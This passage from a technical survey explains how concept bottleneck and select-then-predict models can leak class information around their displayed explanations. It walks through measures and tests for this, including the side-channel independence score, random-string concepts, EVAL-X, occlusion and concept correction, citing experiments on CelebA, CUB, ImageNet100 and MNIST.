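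Debot and Marra measure how much a model relies on its side channel by running it in two modes. The default mode uses the formula unchanged. The bottleneck mode replaces p(z|x) with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every input, so only the concepts can distinguish inputs. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes predict the same class.

For example, suppose a linear model predicts "young" when its concept contributions and side-channel value add up to more than zero. In bottleneck mode, it uses the average side-channel value, −0.1, for all four photographs.

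| Photograph | Concepts | Side channel | Default sum | Bottleneck sum | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 | no |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 | no |
| 4 | −2.0 | 0.3 | −1.7 | −2.1 | yes |

The SIS is 50%. The score also limits how much accuracy the side channel can add, because switching the channel off can change accuracy only on inputs where it changes the answer. With an SIS of 95%, the answer changes on 5% of inputs, so accuracy changes by at most five points.

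The two modes can have a high SIS even if their answers are unrelated. If 80% of the answers in each mode are "no", they will agree 68% of the time by chance. A precise estimate also requires a large test set. Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62% for an SIS of 60% measured on 1,000 inputs, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

Debot and Marra also used the two modes in training. They added a penalty to the loss equal to β times the divergence between the two modes' class probabilities, so a larger β discourages use of the side channel. They tested values of β from 0 to 5 on CelebA and MNIST-Addition. In CelebA, the tasks were to predict whether annotators had labelled a face male, young or attractive, using the other attributes as concepts. In MNIST-Addition, the task was to predict the sum of two handwritten digits, using the digits as concepts. They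 converted concept scores to yes or no before the class prediction and kept the class loss from changing the scores, which limits leakage through the concepts.

Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition, where the digits fully determine the answer. With the penalty, the results depended on the model's final part. On MNIST-Addition, models with a neural network as the final part could keep high accuracy while hardly using the side channel. Models with a linear final part could be accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both, because a linear layer can't compute the sum from the digit labels. A rule-based model had the same problem until Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree. It was then nearly perfect on both measures.

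On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, a higher SIS generally meant lower accuracy, but the first improvements in SIS can reduce accuracy only slightly. The most accurate linear model with the penalty reached 84.75%, compared with 84.94% for the most accurate one without it. With the penalty, the largest weights for "young" were on concepts such as grey hair instead of unlabelled units. The accuracy comparison uses the most accurate of many settings in each group, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses when its SIS is close to 100%.

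Two simpler methods worked less well. One switches off the side channel for random batches during training. The other trains the concepts to predict the class as well as they can alone and uses the side channel for what remains. Both encourage the model to use its concepts, but the side channel can still determine the prediction in close cases. The penalty targets those cases directly, and it also made the models respond more strongly to corrected concepts.

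### A procedure for choosing a design

The choices above suggest the following procedure.

1. Train the baseline well, set the largest acceptable gap and decide how to check the explanation, for example with human labels for a sample of concepts.
2. Try stronger backbones and different concept scorers, and retrain the baseline whenever the backbone changes.
3. Add distillation, start from pretrained weights, introduce the explanation losses in stages and tune their weights.
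4. If the gap is still too large, lengthen the explanation up to a limit that users can read.
5. Try joint training, then embeddings, and finally a side channel with a penalty and a minimum SIS.
6. Stop at the first design whose gap is clearly within the tolerance and whose explanation still passes the check.

The builder should make every choice on validation data and keep the test set for the final design. After each step, the builder records the accuracy and loss of both networks, the number of items in an explanation, the accuracy of the concept scores and, if there is a side channel, the SIS and the accuracy in bottleneck mode. AnyBottle automates part of step 4 with a rule that stops adding concepts once the accuracy gap to the teacher is within a set tolerance.

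Tapli and colleagues' results on ImageNet100 show how this might work with a tolerance of one point. Distillation comes before the new scorer and backbone here because their published comparison of scorers and backbones already includes it.

| Design | Accuracy (%) | Linear probe (%) | Gap (points) | Record for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear concept layer, ResNet-50, SAIL | 82.27 | 91.30 | 9.03 | SAIL separates relevant from irrelevant concepts |
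| With distillation | 85.56 | 91.30 | 5.74 | Random strings as concepts lower accuracy by about 25 points |
| With SigLIP instead of SAIL | 90.12 | 91.30 | 1.18 | SigLIP barely separates relevant from irrelevant concepts |
| With Perception Encoder instead of ResNet-50 | 96.14 | 96.56 | 0.42 | Same concern about SigLIP |

A linear concept layer with distillation would have met the tolerance much sooner, with a gap of 0.93 points on ResNet-50 and SAIL. It is ruled out because linear models do about as well with meaningless concepts as with meaningful ones. The last design in the table also meets the tolerance and needs no embeddings or side channel. Before accepting it, the builder should repeat the random-string test with SigLIP and compare its concept scores with what people see in the images.

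## Testing whether the accuracy comes through the explanation

With SigLIP scores and the Perception Encoder, CBM-Suite came within 0.42 points of its linear probe's accuracy. The gap may be this small because the concepts describe the classes well enough that the classifier loses almost nothing by relying on them, or because class information reaches the prediction by a route that the explanation doesn't show. In the second case, the gap would be just as small with a meaningless explanation. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, so a builder has to change the explanation, or the part of the input it refers to, and measure how the prediction changes.

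### Random strings as concepts

Tapli and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on the concept list by replacing it with two others. One contained 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 random letters, such as "yeoxs", and the other contained words from the Wikipedia page on Roman law. SAIL can still score how well an image matches "yeoxs" because its text encoder turns any string into a list of numbers, so training works just as it does with real concepts.

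When the concept layer was linear, accuracy on ImageNet100 stayed above 85% with either list. The concept layer multiplies the backbone's features f(x) by a matrix W_c, and the final layer multiplies the result by a matrix W_f. The class scores are therefore

W_f · (W_c · f(x)) = (W_f · W_c) · f(x) = W · f(x),

which is a single linear layer on the features, or in other words a linear probe. For example, suppose the backbone has two features, f1 and f2, and the scores for two random strings are a = f1 + f2 and b = f1 − f2. Then (a + b)/2 equals f1 and (a − b)/2 equals f2, so the final layer can recover both features and copy any probe. Training the two layers one after the other doesn't prevent this.

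To solve this, Tapli and colleagues split the concept layer into two linear layers with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative values with zero. If the values before the ReLU are f1 + f2 and f1 − f2, images with features (−2, 1) and (−3, 1) both produce two zeros, and no later layer can distinguish them. With this change, random strings lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, and results varied more across ten runs.

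The drop shows that the concept list now matters. However, the model with real concepts reached about 85.5%, so the model with random strings still classified roughly 60% of the images correctly, compared with 1% for guessing among 100 classes. The ReLU therefore stops the final layer from simply copying the probe, but a great deal of class information still passes through meaningless scores.

### Leakage through soft scores

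Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that a concept's score can predict the class even when the concept itself cannot. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept bottleneck with only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", to predict whether a digit was odd or even. Both concepts were false for every remaining image, so a classifier that used their correct values could only guess and would be right half the time. The bottleneck was right 69% of the time.

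Mahinpei and colleagues trained the concept network first and then kept it fixed, so joint training can't explain this result. It happens because the network outputs probabilities, or soft scores, which depend on how much an image looks like a 4. If most 7s score 0.02 on "is a 4" and most 6s score 0.005, both scores mean "no", but the final layer can separate the digits with a threshold of 0.01. In the experiment, the score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most. A classifier that used only this position could tell odd from even digits with 86% accuracy.

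Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept and Sᵢ its score, the score leaks information about the class Y when

I(Sᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

In the digit example, the right-hand side is zero because the true value never changes. One concept's score can also leak information about a second concept, which happens when the score predicts the second concept better than the first concept's true value does.

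Leakage gets worse when concepts are missing. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, each input encodes three independent numbers, and the class is "yes" if at least two of them are positive. The bottleneck has concepts only for the signs of the first two numbers, which determine the class when they agree but leave it to depend on the third number when they differ. The best AUROC from the two true signs is therefore 0.875, but a jointly trained bottleneck with two soft scores reached 0.999. Each score also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit often failed to learn that concept and sometimes carried information about the other two.

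Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same trade-off. Training the final layer on soft scores improves the class predictions, but it makes the concept predictions less accurate and correction by hand less effective. They attribute this to incomplete concept sets and concept predictors that are too simple. A blurred photograph might show a bird with both a red wing and a hooked bill, or one with neither. A predictor that scores each concept separately can give both a probability of 0.5, but it can't express that they go together. They propose a side channel for information the concepts lack and a predictor that scores the concepts one after another.

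Rounding every concept score to "yes" or "no" is a quick check for leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on two artificial datasets whose concepts were unrelated to the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, after rounding. But a model can pass this check and still leak. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

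### Selectors that encode the label

In a select-then-predict model, the selector's choice of which part of the input to keep can reveal the class. Suppose the selector keeps the first word of every positive film review and the last word of every negative one. The second network can then predict the sentiment perfectly from the word's position, even if the word is "the". The user sees a one-word explanation and a correct prediction, but the selector has done all the classification.

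Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that joint training favours encoding the class in the choice of features. If the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and the training loss penalises every feature kept, then the best solution keeps at most one feature per input. With ten digits, for example, each digit can be assigned its own pixel, so that the choice of pixel identifies the digit regardless of the pixel's brightness. In their experiment, L2X reached 96.0% accuracy on handwritten digits while keeping only one pixel of each image.

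To detect these codes, they trained a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on images with about half of the pixels randomly removed. Because the random choice of pixels carries no information about the digit, EVAL-X can't learn a code and has to use the pixels' values. They then gave it the pixels each selector chose. INVASE is another jointly trained selector. REAL-X, their own design, also trains its classifier on random selections.

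| Method | Accuracy with its own classifier (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels | 97.8 | |
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X has the smallest accuracy gap of the three selectors and by far the worst explanations. Its one-pixel selections are very unlike the half-images that EVAL-X learned from, which could lower its score unfairly, but one pixel can't identify a digit anyway. The experiment also favoured codes, because Jethani and colleagues chose the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the accuracy with all pixels. L2X might encode less if it had to keep more pixels.

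The same pattern appeared on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own classifier to 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to guessing. Two radiologists also ranked four methods on 50 X-rays by whether each method's selections showed enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57.

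Retraining a classifier on the selected inputs would not have exposed the problem, because the new classifier could learn the code too. FRESH's second classifier is trained this way, so its accuracy can't rule out a code, although training does not reward its selector for creating one.

A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a patient's risk depends on a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the blood test to choose the right image and then show only the image. In three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, L2X included the feature in 24% to 62% of its explanations, and REAL-X included it in all of them.

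### How much accuracy the CUB concepts support

Saralajew and colleagues examined where concept classifiers get their accuracy on CUB. They first trained classifiers to predict the species using only the concept labels that people had given each photograph. The best of three types of classifier reached 37.5% accuracy, whereas published concept classifiers often exceed 70%.

Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5% as the middle of a vague range rather than an upper limit, for three reasons. A single crowd worker labelled each photograph, and some workers marked concepts on parts that weren't visible. A yes/no label omits differences of degree that a network can detect, such as how curved a bill is. The usual split leaves only about 24 training photographs per species. They treat accuracy far above 37.5% as a reason to investigate.

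Most concept classifiers on CUB learn instead from Koh and colleagues' labels, which are the same for all birds of a species. These species labels match the crowd workers' labels for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, so a concept layer that perfectly reproduced what the workers saw would score about 82% against the species labels. The models in the audit scored up to 95.8%, which is possible only if they predict concepts that are typical of the species but that nobody marked in the photograph. High concept accuracy on this dataset is therefore partly a sign that the network recognises the species first.

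### What the displayed scores contain

Saralajew and colleagues then tested whether the concept scores shown to users are enough to predict the species. They froze two kinds of trained model and fitted a linear classifier to each model's displayed scores. One kind was the concept embedding model, whose final layer receives a vector for each concept, and the other was a joint bottleneck.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy | From displayed scores | From rounded scores |
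|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | Species | 76.91 | 69.68 | 69.54 |
| Joint bottleneck | Species | 72.64 | 69.03 | 68.45 |
| Embedding model | Photograph | 67.52 | 52.21 | 38.76 |
| Joint bottleneck | Photograph | 58.20 | 57.16 | 52.06 |

The embedding model was more accurate than the classifier that got only its displayed scores, by 7.2 points with species labels and 15.3 points with photograph labels. A linear classifier given the embedding model's internal vectors recovered nearly all of the accuracy, with 75.0% for species labels and 68.6% for photograph labels. The class information missing from the scores is therefore in the vectors, which the user doesn't see.

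The joint bottleneck has no such vectors, but it still shows a difference of 3.6 points with species labels. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that this may partly reflect training, because the model's own final layer was trained together with the backbone, whereas the linear classifier was trained afterwards on fixed scores. Some of the embedding model's 7.2 points could have the same cause. The result for photograph labels is more convincing, since the joint bottleneck's difference there is only 1.0 point. A nonlinear classifier might also recover more from the displayed scores than the linear one did.

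With species labels, each species has its own pattern of yes/no values, and a network that recognises the species can output the whole pattern. The quick check for leakage would not reveal this, because rounding the scores hardly changes accuracy with these labels. With photograph labels, rounding lowers the accuracy recovered from the embedding model's scores by 13.5 points.

### Where the class information enters

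To find out how class information gets into the concept scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that predict species from these scores alone, using a linear classifier. Any class information the models use must therefore be in the scores. The number after BagNet's name is the width of its patches in pixels. All the models below learned from species labels.

| Backbone | Training | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy from scores (%) |
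|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Concepts only | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts only | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Concepts only | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Concepts only | 76.2 | 15.9 |
| BagNet-33 | Concepts and species | 70.6 | 55.0 |

Replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet-33 lowers concept accuracy by 5.4 points and species accuracy by 29.3. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet-50's scores comes from outside the local patch. The declines for the smaller patches are harder to interpret, because a patch nine pixels wide is often too small to show a shape or pattern.

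Joint training gives clearer evidence of leakage, because the backbone and patch size stay the same. It raises species accuracy from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy falls from 90.4% to 70.6%. If the scores helped to identify species only by describing concepts, species accuracy should have fallen too.

Saralajew and colleagues note that BagNet-33's 43% is roughly what the concept labels support. The agreement is loose because the 43% comes from a model trained on species labels, while the 37.5% comes from photograph labels. With photograph labels, BagNet-33 reaches only 25%.

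Some of the accuracy may also come from the overall size of the features. In a standard bottleneck, photographs with larger feature values tended to activate more concepts at once. When Saralajew and colleagues removed differences in size from both the features and the concept weights, concept accuracy hardly changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

### Hiding the part that a concept describes

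A score that depends on a small patch may still depend on the wrong patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the patch behind each BagNet-33 concept score was near the body part in the concept's name. With species labels, the patch was near the named part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. When all birds of a species share the same labels, anything that identifies the species also predicts its tail, and the head is often the best clue to the species. With photograph labels, the figures were 59%, 46% and 8%.

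Occlusion can test this in any image model because it doesn't need a small patch. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of an image that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. They also blurred random areas and unrelated parts as controls. For the BagNet-33 model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the described part lowered the score by 0.437. That drop was 0.355 larger than the drop from blurring random areas, but only 0.153 larger than the drop from blurring an unrelated part.

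Blurring the right part lowered the embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, by just 0.034, barely more than a random blur did. But the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user who compared the explanations before and after the blur would sometimes see almost the same concepts with a different predicted species.

The small change in probability may understate how much the network responds. Probabilities near 1 move very little even when the scores they are computed from change a lot. For example, when the score falls from 6.9 to 3.9, the probability falls only from 0.999 to 0.980. The test would be worth repeating on those scores.

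Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They didn't test every combination of settings, and replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet changes more than the patch size. They compare each model only with its own controls, because the embedding model used a ResNet-18 on whole photographs while the BagNet models used photographs cropped around the bird. They also studied only one dataset, which has noisy labels, and didn't test correction by hand. The audit is therefore good evidence that class information bypasses the concepts on CUB, but its figures don't show exactly how much of a model's accuracy comes through each route.

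### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who also led the work on concept embeddings, argues that some leakage is necessary. When concepts are missing, a strict bottleneck loses class information, so a builder who can't add them must either accept that loss or let the information through some other way.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the model's internal values contain a remainder R, separate from the concepts, that holds the class information the concepts lack:

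I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C).

The other condition is that the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. Correcting "red wing" then updates the wing colour without erasing the remainder's information about the species. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the class loss when every concept score is replaced with its true value.

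The main experiment uses CUB with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, and a hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units reached 73.3%. Their concept scores were about equally good, with an AUROC of 0.939 for the strict model and 0.937 for the hybrid. Correcting concepts raised the hybrid's accuracy substantially with the extra loss term but had little effect without it.

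Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models' final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different starting weights. Without the extra loss term, the average fell to 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way as a model that people already consider interpretable.

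The comparison leaves out most of the final layer. Many small weights on 500 unlabelled units can together outweigh five large ones, so the overlap doesn't measure how often the concepts determine the prediction. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would measure this more directly. The 25.7-point advantage over the strict model also comes from information that the 22 concepts don't show.

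Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are missing, a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either. The correct species may indeed depend on a concept that isn't listed. But if a strict bottleneck uses yes/no concepts, its final layer receives only the displayed values, so the user can see everything that layer used, even when the prediction is wrong. The hybrid is the better choice for a builder who wants accuracy and useful corrections, but a poor one for someone who has to justify each decision by the listed concepts alone.

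### A sequence of tests

A builder should test random explanation units first, because a meaningless concept layer can pass the next test. The builder replaces the concepts with the same number of random strings and retrains the model with the same settings. The number matters because Mahinpei and colleagues found more leakage with more random concepts. If the concept labels come from people, the builder can replace them with labels from an arbitrary rule about the input. The model fails if it is about as accurate with random units as with real ones. A selector fails the equivalent test if its accuracy falls sharply under an independent classifier trained on random selections, as L2X's did, from 96.0% to 11.4%.

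The next test probes the displayed scores. The builder exports what the user sees, with the same number of decimals, and trains a linear and a small nonlinear classifier to predict the model's answers from it. The target is the model's answers rather than the correct classes because two classifiers can be similarly accurate and still often disagree, as with FLINT. If neither classifier can reproduce most of the answers on new inputs, the model is using something that the explanation doesn't show. If they succeed with the displayed scores but fail when the scores are rounded further, the class information is in small differences that most users would ignore.

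The third test is occlusion, which is needed because scores can determine the class without describing what their names suggest. The builder hides the part that a concept refers to, then hides random areas and other parts of about the same size for comparison. Signs of failure include a score that hardly changes when the predicted class does, or a wing score that falls more when the head is hidden than when the wing is. For text, the builder can delete the phrase that a concept refers to and use other phrases of the same length as controls.

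In the last test, the builder replaces concept scores with true values by hand, one at a time, and plots accuracy against the number of corrections. The true values should describe the individual input, because values assigned to a whole species would reveal the class. A flat curve means that the final layer makes little use of the concepts. A falling curve means that the layer uses the scores in a way that conflicts with their names, or that the corrected scores differ too much from those it was trained on.

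Chen and colleagues give a bound that includes this second problem. After k corrections, the error rate is at most

½ · (H(Y) − I(Y;C_k)) + √(ε/2),

where C_k is the set of scores after the corrections and ε measures how far their distribution is from the one in training. Better concept information lowers the first term, but leakage and the change from soft to yes/no values can raise ε. An ε of only 0.02 adds 10 percentage points to the bound, so even correct concept values come with a much weaker guarantee.

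A rising curve doesn't rule out leakage, since Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model also improves with corrections. To check for leakage, the builder can train a separate classifier on the true concept values alone and compare its accuracy with the model's after every concept has been corrected. If the model is clearly more accurate, it is still getting class information from outside the concepts.
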